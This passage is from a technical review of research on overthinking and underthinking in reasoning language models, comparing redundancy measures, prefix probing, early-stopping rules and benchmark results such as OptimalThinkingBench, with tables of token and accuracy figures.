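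Across five thinking models and five tests in mathematics and science, 41% to 52% of tokens came after the golden step. The share was over half even for the strongest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking.

This measure uses the model's own final answer as the reference, even though that answer may be wrong. If a model settles on a wrong answer early, the measure counts all its later reasoning as redundant, although the model still needed to find its mistake. The answer may also change after the golden step and then change back. In the second version of the counting example, the model reaches 66 in step 5, corrects it to 67, and returns to 66 for a different reason. Step 5 is the golden step, so both the correction and the new mistake count as redundant.

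*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used the first answer of any kind as its reference point. In eight thinking models, 16.8% to 47.8% of tokens came after that answer. The table applies the three reference points to the counting example, using the invented token counts.

| Reference point | Study | Tokens after it, answer 67 | Tokens after it, answer 66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First correct answer | Chen and colleagues | 50% | 50% |
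| First trial answer that matches the final one | Min and colleagues | 50% | 67.5% |
| First answer of any kind | Kang and colleagues | 67.5% | 67.5% |

These figures assume that the model's trial answers match what it has written. But a model cut off after step 3 might work out the overlap without writing it down and answer 67, which would make step 3 the golden step. None of the three measures is comparable with DeltaBench's figure of 27% redundant sections, because that figure comes from human judgements of usefulness.

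### Testing easy and hard questions together

A model could do well on all of these measures by stopping at its first answer, even if that made it fail hard questions. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) therefore pairs easy questions, which test for overthinking, with hard ones, which test whether a model reasons enough. The paper uses "underthinking" for any case of too little reasoning, not just for abandoning a promising idea.

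The easy half has 133 simple mathematics problems and 1,327 general questions from 72 subject areas, such as how many centimetres long a one-metre steel rod is. A language model wrote the general questions, and the researchers kept only those for which all eight sampled answers agreed with the reference answer. For the hard half, they looked for types of puzzle on which a small thinking model beat a much larger non-thinking one by more than ten percentage points. They generated 550 puzzles of these types and added 60 competition problems.

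For the easy half, the researchers calculate accuracy under a token limit. A correct answer counts only if the model used fewer than *t* thinking tokens. They average this accuracy over every limit from 0 to 1,000, which gives the area under the curve of accuracy against *t*. A correct answer with no thinking scores 1 point, one with 200 thinking tokens scores 0.8, and one with 1,000 or more scores 0. The hard half has no penalty for thinking tokens. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two halves, so a model needs to do well on both to score highly.

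The researchers tested 33 models. The table shows the best closed model, the best open-weight model, and another open-weight model with thinking on and off.

| Model | Easy: accuracy | Easy: thinking tokens | Easy: score | Hard: accuracy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97.5% | 235 | 78.6 | 65.0% | 71.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.1% | 154 | 83.3 | 57.9% | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, thinking | 98.3% | 1,632 | 14.6 | 55.5% | 23.2 |
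| Qwen3-235B-A22B, not thinking | 96.9% | 0 | 96.7 | 18.9% | 31.7 |

These models are from 2025, so the ranking is out of date, but the Qwen results show how much the score depends on the 1,000-token limit. Qwen3-235B-A22B scores higher overall with thinking off, although it then solves only a third as many hard questions. With a 5,000-token limit, its easy score with thinking on would be at least 65 and its combined score about 60. The right limit depends on how long a user will wait for an answer to an easy question.

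When Aggarwal and colleagues added irrelevant options to the benchmark's multiple-choice questions, each one lengthened the reasoning by about 42 tokens. Models also wrote more when the answer was a number, even if the question only asked for a simple fact. Both results suggest that the length of the reasoning depends partly on the form of the question and not only on its difficulty.

### Phrases that mark circling

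Phrases are an easier sign of redundancy to check, because a program can search for them without knowing the answer or probing the model. In July 2026, Lee, Dai and colleagues published six signals of redundancy. Five detect repeated wording, hedging ("wait", "not sure"), changes of strategy ("alternatively", "dead end"), contradictions ("can't be right") and recomputed numbers. The sixth flags traces that are unusually long for the problem.

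Changes of strategy were the best single predictor of failure. The phrases that mark them appeared 4.1 to 4.3 times as often per trace in wrong traces as in right ones. But wrong traces tend to be longer, which gives any phrase more chances to appear.

To control for length, the researchers sorted 960 traces from a small Nemotron model into five groups by word count. Among traces of similar length, hedging was about as common in right traces as in wrong ones, and changes of strategy were rare in both. Recomputed numbers best distinguished wrong traces from right ones. In the shortest group, wrong traces had 14.6 recomputed numbers per 100 words, compared with 4.9 in right traces. The gap appeared in every group except the longest.

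Even this signal is crude because it flags any number that appears at least three times near an arithmetic sign, whether the model is working out the same number again or using it in a new calculation. Wrong traces also tend to come from harder problems, which may involve more arithmetic.

Some of these phrases can be a good sign. Lee, Dai and colleagues trained a model with penalties for reasoning that led away from a correct answer. Their model changed strategy 41% less often than one trained without the penalties, but it used contradiction phrases 13% more often, and its average accuracy was 1.3 points higher. They interpret the extra contradictions as the model detecting and correcting its mistakes.

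Repeating an answer also appears to relate to success differently than recomputing a number does. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared several attempts by one model at the same problem and found that successful attempts repeated their answers more often than unsuccessful ones.

Wei and colleagues think overthinking develops partly because a common form of reinforcement learning gives every token in a successful response the same credit, which can reward needless checks along with the reasoning that found the answer. In their experiment, training made phrases associated with checking more frequent both before and after the first correct answer in a response.

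### The hindsight objection

A check can be called redundant only after it has been made and has found no error. Step 8 of the counting example was a reasonable precaution so soon after a miscount, and outcome efficiency counts it as waste only because 67 matches the answer key. If 67 had been wrong, the same check could have led to a correction.

Wei and colleagues partly accept this point. They use the first correct answer as a boundary for analysis but do not assume that every later token is redundant. They also avoid cutting a trace exactly there, because the answer may appear in the middle of an unfinished calculation.

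Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues propose a definition of overthinking that depends less on the outcome of a single trace. They divide traces into "sub-thoughts", each of which contains an answer, and measure how average accuracy changes with each additional one. Overthinking begins when the gain falls below a chosen threshold. On date arithmetic, Qwen3-235B-A22B answered 63.25% of questions correctly after eight sub-thoughts and 62.05% after nine, so the ninth did not help on average, though it may have corrected some answers.

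This is a better standard for judging a habit of checking, but it still relies partly on hindsight. The researchers needed an answer key to draw the curve, and they chose a different threshold for each of two models after looking at the curve.

Defenders of the redundancy measures can reply that late checks rarely change an answer. Kang and colleagues examined the passages of reasoning between each candidate answer and the next. The answer stayed the same after over 90% of these passages, and for most models fewer than 2% of them turned a wrong answer into a right one. All the reasoning after the first answer raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

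Checks in the middle of a trace are somewhat more useful. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 classify a model's rechecks of intermediate results, and 85% to 95% only confirmed the result. But when they collected 10,000 checks from a different set of problems, GPT-5 rated about 30% as necessary. The share of useful checks therefore seems to vary with the problems or with how researchers select the checks. ReasoningFlow also found that thinking models' explicit corrections along the way improved their steps on average.

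Another reply is that models reflect more on easier problems, where they are less likely to be wrong. Chen and colleagues found this pattern, and Kang and colleagues later found it too. In Long and colleagues' study, every model had its highest share of reflective steps on the easiest of the four tests. If models checked their work mainly because they were uncertain, they would probably reflect more on harder problems.

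*Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) argues that models also carry a usable signal that they have finished reasoning, but that the usual way of generating text hides it. According to The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution*, the researchers had models follow several lines of reasoning at once and kept those with the highest average probability. These lines were shorter and more accurate, and the marker that stops the reasoning was the most probable next token at the end of each.

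If the signal is present while a model is reasoning, the model could avoid some useless checks without hindsight. However, the signal came from comparing several lines of reasoning, which a model writing a single trace can't do. Training on the selected traces still carried some of the benefit over to ordinary use. One 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 91.6% to 93%, while its average response length fell from 3,871 to 2,141 tokens.

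### Whether shortened reasoning keeps its accuracy

If the extra reasoning is really redundant, removing it should leave accuracy unchanged. Several of these studies tried this.

| What the researchers did | Change in tokens | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped at the first answer (Kang and colleagues) | −29.9% | −3.8 |
| Stopped at the first or third answer, depending on the question (Kang and colleagues) | −24.5% | −2.9 |
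| Suppressed every recheck of an intermediate result (Long and colleagues) | −11% to −13% | −1.4 to −2.5 |
| Suppressed only the rechecks that seemed unlikely to help (Long and colleagues) | −8% to −9% | −0.9 to +0.6 |
| Trained on solutions cut at the first correct answer (Chen and colleagues) | −58% | −2.0 |
| Did the same but kept one confirming solution (Chen and colleagues) | −45% | −0.2 |

Removing all the checks lowered average accuracy in each study, so the checks helped somewhat as a group. Keeping some of them recovered less than a quarter of the loss in Kang and colleagues' study, but most of it in the other two. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on MATH500, keeping a single confirming solution recovered 1.8 of the 2 points lost.

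Long and colleagues' selective method is the best answer to the hindsight objection because it predicts whether a check is unnecessary before the result is known. When a model begins a recheck, a program finds the 30 most similar checks from earlier traces. If more than 80% of those were unnecessary, the program inserts an instruction to move on. Average accuracy rose slightly for two models and fell slightly for a third. Some useless checks can therefore be predicted, but removing them saved less than a tenth of the tokens.

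Min and colleagues saved more, an average of 26.2%. Their method looks for steps that repeat earlier content, then tests whether the model's answer is confident and stable. They report that accuracy held up on average, but that average gives each test equal weight, including two AIME tests of only 30 problems each. In the three models shown in the main results, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 2.7 points on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, and most of the gains came from the AIME tests.

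They also show that stopping as soon as an answer looks settled is risky. When they applied a rule that stops once the model is highly confident, the answer at that point was wrong in 44% of cases, and in 42% of those failures the model would have corrected itself if it had continued. With a rule that stops after three identical trial answers in a row, the answer was wrong in 64% of cases, and the model would have corrected itself in 55% of those.

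Even one additional check can affect accuracy. When Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues stopped Qwen3-32B after two consecutive checks of the same answer, its accuracy on date arithmetic fell from 83.8% to 68.9%. With a third check, accuracy was 80.2%, and responses were still about 40% shorter than normal. The same two-check rule raised the accuracy of Qwen3-235B-A22B, so a stopping point that suits one model may be too early for another.

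Methods for shortening a model's reasoning can also look better than they are if researchers test them only on easy questions. Aggarwal and colleagues tried six combinations of a model and a published shortening method. Five lowered accuracy on the hard half of OptimalThinkingBench, by up to 13.1 points.

Reasoning that adds little to one answer may still be useful for training. Kang and colleagues trained two models on traces that either stopped at the first correct answer or continued through up to five further confirmations, keeping total tokens equal. Training on the most confirmations raised accuracy by about four points on average. Nearly all of the gain came from more accurate first answers rather than later corrections. The researchers suggest that the longer traces exposed the models to more ways to solve each problem.

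Whether late reasoning is worth keeping in everyday use depends on how serious a wrong answer would be. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, it used 4,524 fewer tokens per question and got 3.8 fewer questions right in every 100. The reasoning they removed had therefore used about 119,000 tokens for each additional right answer. That might be worthwhile for checking a drug dose but not for checking homework.

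## When further reasoning loses a correct answer

A model that keeps reasoning can lose a correct answer it already has, although stopping it early can prevent it from reaching one. In the second version of the counting example, the loss is visible because both 67 and 66 appear in the trace. Most steps in a long trace contain no answer, so researchers use prefix probing to find out what the model would have answered at a given step.

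### Prefix probing

For *Thinking Past the Answer*, from June 2026, the researchers probed each trace as follows:

1. The model writes a full trace for a question.
2. A program splits the trace into short pieces at its line breaks.
3. For each cut, the program returns the question and the trace up to that point (a prefix) to the model. It adds the sentence "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and opens an answer box. The first prefix is empty, so there the model answers without any reasoning.
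4. The model fills in the box, and a small language model extracts the answer.
5. The program compares each of these trial answers with the answer key.

Let *z*ᵢ be 1 if the trial answer after the first *i* of *n* pieces is right, and 0 if it is wrong. The paper's definitions are then:

- first correct prefix: τ = the smallest *i* for which *z*ᵢ = 1
- harmful overthinking: *h* = 1 if τ exists and *z*ₙ = 0, and otherwise *h* = 0
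- harmful overthinking rate: *H* = the average of *h* over all questions in the test

In the counting example, τ falls at step 7 if the model's trial answers match what it has written. The value of *h* is 1 in the version that ends on 66 and 0 in the version that ends on 67, where steps 8 and 9 are verbose overthinking.

The tests covered five models that reason about images (DualMind-VLM, MM-Eureka, ThinkLite-VL, VL-Rethinker and R1-VL) on six sets of visual questions, and Qwen3 and InternS1 on text alone. The table gives some of the results.

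| Model | Test | Accuracy with no reasoning | Accuracy with the full trace | Accuracy at the first correct prefix | *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-Rethinker | Diagrams (AI2D) | 82.4% | 83.6% | 90.7% | 7.1% |
| VL-Rethinker | General visual questions (MMStar) | 62.7% | 63.0% | 76.7% | 13.7% |
| MM-Eureka | Visual mathematics (MathVerse) | 38.6% | 48.2% | 59.5% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3 | GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
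| Qwen3 | AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1 | GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| InternS1 | AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

The largest average gain for the visual models was 21 points, on the mathematics test MathVision, where accuracy rose from 32% to 53%. The gain always equals *H*, apart from rounding, because stopping at the first correct prefix turns every case of harmful overthinking into a right answer and leaves all other results unchanged. Stopping this way requires the answer key, so nobody could use it to answer new questions.

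### Early stopping and the causes of the loss

A model without the answer key could instead stop once its answer seems to have settled. The researchers tested this by stopping each trace when the trial answer had stayed the same for a set number of cuts.

| Rule | Accuracy | Pieces of reasoning | *H* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 66.5% | 17.2 | 10.1% |
| Stop after five identical answers | 64.3% | 8.9 | 18.4% |
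| Stop after two identical answers | 63.2% | 5.1 | 14.1% |

The rule shortened the reasoning but lowered accuracy, probably because the model can settle on a wrong answer before it reaches the right one, as Min and colleagues found with a similar rule. The rise in *H* is less trustworthy. Accuracy and *H* together give the share of questions that the model answered correctly at some cut, and shortening a fixed set of traces cannot raise that share. It rises from 76.6% to 82.7% with the five-answer rule, so the runs must have differed in some other way, such as using new traces.

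The paper also compares VL-Rethinker with DualMind-VLM, which its developers trained to decide whether a question needs long reasoning. DualMind-VLM's outputs were about half as long, and it had nearly the same accuracy. Its *H* was 8.6%, compared with 11.1% for VL-Rethinker. Shorter traces may go with somewhat fewer lost correct answers, but these are two different models.

To find out why models lost correct answers, the researchers used a model judge to label the main error after the last correct trial answer in 4,842 harmful traces from the visual tests. Calculation errors were not the most common type for any pairing of model and test. Visual errors were the most common on most tests that depend on perception, and reached 73.8% for ThinkLite-VL on MathVision. Logical errors were the most common on MathVerse, where they reached 70.9% for R1-VL.

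In one visual error, a model counted six missing bricks correctly, then claimed that two were missing on the right and changed its total to five. In one logical error, a model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared. It then changed its answer to herring, although it stated in its explanation that herring would increase.

The logical category is broad. It includes contradictions, irrelevant detours and any change of answer that no new visual or numerical evidence supports. It would probably include cases where the model only switched back and forth between two options.

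### Lucky hits

Wavering is a problem for the whole method because a model can give a right trial answer without having solved the problem. On a question with four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, and a model can guess many times in a long trace. Ten independent guesses include the right option at least once with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. If the trace then ends on a wrong option, the method counts it as harmful overthinking even though the model never solved the problem.

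Real trial answers are not independent, because neighbouring prefixes share most of their text. On VMCBench, one of the visual tests, all the questions are multiple-choice. The five models ended wrong on 23.5% of them, including 8.0% of all questions where they had been right at some cut. About a third of the wrong final answers thus followed a correct trial answer, far fewer than independent guessing would produce.

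But a small amount of wavering could also produce a figure of one third. If every trace that ended wrong had also tried one of the other three options at random, one in three of those traces would have hit the right answer. The figure therefore rules out constant random guessing, but luck could still account for much of it.

The researchers reply that luck should matter most on multiple-choice questions, but they found more harmful overthinking on free-form ones (a rate of 0.24, compared with 0.11 for multiple choice). These rates are shares of the questions that a model had right at some cut, not of all questions, so they aren't directly comparable with *H*.

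They also depend on how hard the questions are, because a model that ends wrong more often has more chances to lose a right answer. On MathVision, which mixes the two formats, the models ended wrong on 68% of questions. On 21% of all questions, they ended wrong after being right at some cut. That is about a third of the wrong answers, as on VMCBench. Harder questions could therefore explain much of the gap between the formats.

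The AIME results are better evidence that the early correct answers weren't luck. The answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and Qwen3 lost a correct answer on a third of the problems. Its traces averaged 372 pieces, but it reached the first correct answer after an average of about 30. Thirty random guesses would include the right number 3% of the time. However, the test has only 30 problems, and some of the early answers may have come from memory, since Qwen3 got a quarter of the problems right without any reasoning.

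The researchers also checked whether the first correct prefix depends on the details of the procedure. They repeated the MathVision test on VL-Rethinker with three random seeds, two wordings of the forced ending and two models for extracting answers. Questions that needed little reasoning in one run generally needed little in the others. The wording of the ending made the largest difference.

If the hits were purely lucky, new traces should have changed this order. But a few extreme groups could account for much of the agreement. A model will reliably answer some questions at once and never answer others, and the order of the questions in between could still be largely random. A model that always favours the same option would also get the same lucky hits in every run.

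Trial answers can also depend heavily on the last few lines of the trace. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) inserted a hint towards a wrong answer into traces that had just given a right one. When made to answer immediately, the model gave the hinted answer in 64.4% of cases. A trial answer may therefore be wrong because the model was only considering a wrong idea, or right because it had mentioned the right option in passing.

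One remedy is to ignore trial answers that the model gives with little confidence. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) sets the threshold at *p*₀ + α(*p*ₙ − *p*₀), where *p*₀ and *p*ₙ are the model's confidence at the start and end of the trace. The researchers tried values of α from 0.3 to 0.7, and the number of trial answers that counted as genuine varied with α and the test. On logic puzzles, confident wrong answers were common even at the strictest setting, so confidence alone doesn't show that a model has found the solution.

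### Step-wise Truncation Probing

Another remedy is to collect many answers at each point where the reasoning is cut off and measure how often they are right. Guan, Li and colleagues call their version Step-wise Truncation Probing in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (October 2026).

The researchers tested GPT-OSS-20B, two Qwen3 thinking models and three smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The questions came from AIME (90 problems from three years), MATH500, GPQA and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Each model wrote 16 traces for each of the 963 questions, for 92,448 traces in total. The researchers split the traces at blank lines and merged short blocks until the steps averaged about 256 tokens. At every cut, they kept the reasoning up to that point fixed and had the model answer 16 times.

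Let *P*(*k*) be the share of right answers after *k* steps and *L*(*k*) the number of thinking tokens up to that point. The full trace has *n* steps, and *k*\* is the earliest cut at which *P* reaches its highest value. The two measures are:

Overthinking Ratio = 1 − *L*(*k*\*)/*L*(*n*)

Accuracy Degradation = *P*(*k*\*) − *P*(*n*)

Suppose a trace of 1,000 tokens is cut after 0, 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 tokens, and the model answers 16 times at each cut. It gets 2, 6, 15, 15 and 12 answers right, respectively. Accuracy first peaks at 500 tokens, so the Overthinking Ratio is 50%. Accuracy falls from 15/16 to 12/16 by the end of the trace, so the Accuracy Degradation is 18.75 percentage points. *Thinking Past the Answer* would take only one answer at each cut and record whether a correct answer was lost.

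On average, 64.3% of thinking tokens came after the best cut, and accuracy at the end was 9.03 points lower than at that cut.

| Test | Overthinking Ratio | Accuracy Degradation | Average thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 78.8% | 1.83 points | 3,678 |
| GPQA | 61.4% | 16.98 points | 5,668 |
| LiveCodeBench | 59.9% | 12.42 points | 10,659 |
| AIME | 57.2% | 4.88 points | 13,121 |

How much a model writes after its best cut is a poor guide to how often it loses a correct answer. Across the 24 combinations of model and test, Overthinking Ratio and Accuracy Degradation had a weak negative correlation of −0.330. The models' reasoning was most redundant on MATH500, where they lost the least accuracy. On GPQA, they lost over nine times as much accuracy with less redundancy. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking had the highest average Overthinking Ratio of the six models (74.4%) and the lowest Accuracy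 Degradation (5.64 points).

The difficulty of the test probably explains part of this. The models answered about 95% of MATH500 correctly, and a model is unlikely to change its answer after solving an easy problem. GPQA is harder and has four options per question, so an uncertain model can switch between them. Guessing among options cannot explain the loss on LiveCodeBench, where the model has to write a program that passes tests.

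Two traces by the same model for the same question differed on average by 20 points in Overthinking Ratio and 10 points in Accuracy Degradation. A single trace is therefore weak evidence of whether a question makes a model overthink.

### Choosing the best of many noisy cuts

Averaging 16 answers reduces the effect of one lucky guess, but choosing the best cut reintroduces some luck, because the cut with the highest measured accuracy, *k*\*, is often one where the model happened to do better than usual. Accuracy Degradation is measured from this maximum, so it can never be negative, and random variation can create a loss but not a gain.

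The effect can be large. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly at each of 20 cuts, which is close to the average number of cuts on GPQA. Further reasoning then neither helps nor harms. With 16 answers per cut, the best cut would still have a measured accuracy of about 73% on average, so the measured loss would be about 23 points. This is close to the worst case, because measured accuracy varies much less when a model nearly always gives the same answer.

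Guan and colleagues tested the effect by discarding some of their recorded answers.

| Answers per cut | Overthinking Ratio | Accuracy Degradation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 74.7% | 11.07 points |
| 8 | 69.1% | 9.87 points |
| 12 | 66.2% | 9.34 points |
| 16 | 64.3% | 9.03 points |

Both measures were still falling at 16 answers, and the researchers acknowledge that 16 may not be enough to find the true best cut. Going from four answers to eight lowered the loss by 1.20 points, and going from eight to 16 lowered it by another 0.84. If each further doubling had about 70% of the effect of the one before, the loss would settle near 7 points. This rough projection suggests that most of the average loss is not sampling noise, though noise could account for more of the loss on GPQA than on MATH500.

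Their 95% interval for the average loss, 8.36 to 9.72 points, accounts for the choice of questions and traces but not for this problem, because it keeps the recorded answers fixed.

A better correction would use half of the answers to choose the cut and the other half to score it. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) did this for a related problem: choosing, with an answer key, how many sampled answers should vote on each question. The best choice seemed to raise accuracy by 14 points for one model and 17 for another. Choosing and scoring on separate halves lowered these maximum gains by 2.2 and 2.6 points.

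*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* cuts each trace at the first correct trial answer, regardless of how the original trace ended, instead of choosing the best cut. It used 379 traces by a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH problems, all with a correct trial answer within the first 2,048 tokens. When the model continued from the cut, it ended on the correct answer in 94.8% of cases. Inserting "Let me redo the solution carefully" made no clear difference (95.8%).

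This small model therefore seldom lost a correct answer it had reached early in mathematics, even when told to start again. The result is consistent with the small loss Guan and colleagues found on MATH500. It is harder to reconcile with the AIME figures in *Thinking Past the Answer*, but those problems are much harder and there are few of them. A similar experiment on GPQA or programming problems would be more informative, because the measured losses there are larger.

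### What a stopping rule could achieve

Guan and colleagues also calculated how much different stopping rules could gain if they always made the best choice. The full traces had an accuracy of 72.33%.

| What the rule chooses | Highest accuracy | Token budget needed to match the full traces |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning or none, for each question | About 73% | 71.4% |
| A token limit for each question | About 76% | 35.0% |
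| A separate stopping point for each trace | About 81% | 14.2% |

These are upper limits, since each rule uses the correct answers to choose where to stop. The 81% comes from cutting each trace at its best point, so it includes all the inflation from picking the best of many. The 76% is probably more reliable because each token limit applies to all 16 traces for a question, so chance variations partly cancel. That leaves a possible gain of about four points from stopping at the right time, and a practical rule would gain less because it has to predict the right limit.

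A usable rule has to rely on signs such as the model's confidence. Guan and colleagues adapted three published methods, one of each type, and each fell below its limit. One of them, ThinkBrake, stops when the model is nearly as likely to end its reasoning as to write the next word. This indicates that the model is ready to stop, but its answer may still be wrong.

*TERMINATOR* (2026) trains a program to recognise where the answer first appears in a trace. On MATH-500, the program usually stopped the model six or seven tokens after that point. On GPQA, when the answer appeared early, it typically let the model continue for much longer. Its predictions showed no sharp change on GPQA or AIME that would mark a good place to stop. The signal is therefore clearest on problems like those in MATH-500, where models lose the fewest correct answers. An effective stopping rule could save many tokens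 on these problems but would do little for accuracy.

### Underthinking

A model can also fail by abandoning a good approach before it produces an answer. Wang, Liu and colleagues named this underthinking in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (January 2025). They studied QwQ-32B-Preview and versions of DeepSeek-R1 on hard mathematics and science problems.

They first split each response into "thoughts", stretches of reasoning that follow one approach. A language model searched for expressions such as "alternatively" and classified whether each one marked a real change of approach. Two other models received the correct answer and assessed whether each thought could lead to it. A thought counted as correct if at least one of these models gave a yes with full confidence.

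The underthinking score covers only wrong responses:

underthinking score = (1/*N*) Σ (1 − *T̂*ᵢ/*T*ᵢ)

*N* is the number of wrong responses, *T*ᵢ is the length of response *i* in tokens, and *T̂*ᵢ is the number of tokens up to the end of its first correct thought. If a response has no correct thought, *T̂*ᵢ equals *T*ᵢ and the response adds nothing to the score.

In one example, QwQ-32B-Preview had to find a point that satisfied two equations. It recognised that the equations described ellipses, which was a workable start, but then went through 24 more thoughts and ended with a guess. The first thought ended after 411 of 7,681 tokens, which gives a score of 1 − 411/7,681, or 94.6%.

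By this test, more than 70% of wrong responses contained at least one correct thought, but errors by the judges could produce a similar figure. Wang and colleagues checked the judges on the final thoughts of 90 responses to AIME problems. The judges accepted 82.9% of thoughts that ended in a right answer and rejected 81.8% of those that ended in a wrong one. If they wrongly accept 18.2% of bad thoughts, and these errors are independent, they will accept at least one thought in 87% of responses made up of ten bad thoughts. The errors are probably related within a response, which would lower this figure, but the 70% is still weak evidence that models usually start well.

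Comparing models by their underthinking scores can also mislead, because each model fails on different questions. On AIME 2024, the score was 37.0% for DeepSeek-R1 and 65.0% for QwQ-32B-Preview, but DeepSeek-R1's figure is based on only about eight problems it got wrong. On the hardest MATH500 problems, DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate than QwQ-32B-Preview yet had the higher underthinking score.

Wang and colleagues also tried to keep models from changing approach too soon by making words such as "alternatively" less likely during the first 600 tokens of each thought. QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 38.3% to 44.1%, averaged over 32 attempts per problem. Its accuracy rose by 0.6 and 1.5 points on the other two tests, and DeepSeek-R1's rose by one point on AIME. Changing approach too soon therefore seems to cause some wrong answers, though far fewer than one might infer from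 the 70%.

### One trace with two labels

A trace that begins with a correct approach but reaches a wrong answer can count as underthinking in one study and overthinking in another. Suppose a model working on the counting problem adds 50 and 33, notes that it must subtract the overlap, and then switches to listing the numbers one by one. It misses one and answers 66. A judge using Wang and colleagues' method would probably call this underthinking, because the abandoned approach leads to the correct answer, 67. But if the model answers 67 when the trace is cut before the switch, prefix probing counts the same trace as harmful overthinking.

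| Study | What must have happened before the wrong answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | A thought could have led to the right answer | Underthinking |
| *Thinking Past the Answer* | A forced answer was right at some cut | Harmful overthinking |
| Guan and colleagues | Answers were right more often at an earlier cut than at the end | Accuracy Degradation |
| *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* | The right answer appeared in the trace | Overthinking |

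Harmful overthinking occurs when a model has already found the correct answer but keeps reasoning and loses it. A model that has found only a good approach does need to keep reasoning, and its error is underthinking if it abandons that approach too early.

Prefix probing can distinguish the two if the model must answer immediately. The single trial answers in *Thinking Past the Answer* come close to this, because the forced ending opens the answer box. Guan and colleagues allow up to 4,096 new tokens for each answer and instruct the model to reason step by step on mathematics problems. A model can therefore finish a promising approach while writing its answer, and the measure will count the rest of the original trace as overthinking.

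When Guan and colleagues removed all of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's thinking, the model still answered 81.6% of MATH500 correctly. It presumably did much of the reasoning in its answer instead, where the Overthinking Ratio does not count it.

### Overthinking in quantized models

*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, also from June 2026, uses the rule in the last row of the table. The researchers used the 500 problems of MATH-500 to compare the normal version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with several quantized versions, which store the weights with fewer bits to save memory.

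Quantizing the weights to three bits with AWQ lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 47.0% and lengthened the average trace from about 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. Wrong answers rose from 72 to 265, and the share that GPT-5 labelled as overthinking rose from 26% (19 answers) to 52% (139 answers).

These figures depend on the rule GPT-5 used for labelling, which gives overthinking priority over every other type of error. The researchers report over 95% agreement with human labels on a sample. This shows that GPT-5 applied the categories much as people did, but not that overthinking caused the errors. If the correct answer is a small number, it might also appear by chance as an intermediate result, especially in a longer trace.

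The label also covers both a model that changes its answer and one that never gives an answer. In the paper's example, the quantized model has to find the largest eight-digit binary number. It correctly works out 255, but then its reasoning keeps returning to what "eight-digit" means and never finishes. It has not replaced 255 with a wrong answer, and a higher token limit or a rule for ending repetitive traces might have been enough for it to give the correct one.

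The researchers then made 50 words and word forms less likely, including "wait", "but" and "alternatively". In the three-bit model, overthinking errors fell from 139 to 58, but other errors rose by ten, so total errors fell from 265 to 194. Penalising random words did not reduce overthinking errors.

The reported accuracy gain is probably somewhat overstated because the researchers tried eight penalty strengths and reported the best result for each version of the model. But average accuracy across the quantized versions stayed about the same or improved slightly at every strength, while traces became 12% to 23% shorter.

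The remedy closely resembles the one for underthinking, since both discourage words such as "alternatively". The penalty may therefore have worked by keeping some models from abandoning a correct answer and others from leaving a good approach too soon. Comparing trial answers just before the penalised words would help to show which happened more often.

### Errors made only in thinking mode

Some models let users switch thinking off, which gives researchers another way to look for questions that a model answers correctly only when it doesn't reason first. In *Thinking in a Crowd*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen3-8B and Hunyuan-7B the same 6,828 multiple-choice science questions with thinking on and off.

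| Result | Qwen3-8B | Hunyuan-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both modes | 85.31% | 62.60% |
| Right only with thinking | 10.91% | 20.45% |
| Right only without thinking | 1.05% | 7.50% |
| Wrong in both modes | 2.72% | 9.45% |

Thinking helped both models far more often than it harmed them. Zhao and colleagues examined the questions that each model got right only without thinking and found five causes:

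- analysing a minor detail too closely and missing the main point
- applying a correct rule where it does not fit
- reasoning correctly but giving a different final answer
- relying on false facts
- failing to choose between several interpretations

The third cause is a failure to report the result, so changing the amount of reasoning would not necessarily fix it. The other causes could occur in any trace, and finding them does not show that the model had a correct answer before it began to reason.

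Luck is again a plausible explanation for many of these cases. Some of the questions have only two options, so a model that guesses without thinking will often be right. Of the questions each model got wrong with thinking, Qwen3-8B got 28% right without thinking and Hunyuan-7B got 44% right. Guessing among two to four options would get 25% to 50% right.

False information in the question reduced the benefit of thinking. When Zhao and colleagues added two misleading statements, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 77.0% with thinking and from 86.4% to 74.9% without it. Qwen3-8B still did slightly better with thinking, but Hunyuan-7B did about one percentage point worse. The models may have built on the false statements in their extra reasoning instead of rejecting them.

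Comparing the two modes also differs from probing a trace because it uses two separate attempts, and a model can answer the same question differently even with the same settings. Asking each question many times in both modes would show which questions the model reliably gets right without thinking but reliably gets wrong with it.

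## Labelling faults, answers and overthinking together in question answering and code

Testing a model at different points in a trace, or with thinking on and off, can show that it lost a correct answer, but finding out what was wrong with the reasoning still requires reading the trace. In 2025, two groups of researchers each labelled faulty steps, wrong answers and overthinking in the same traces, one for questions that draw on several documents and the other for programming.

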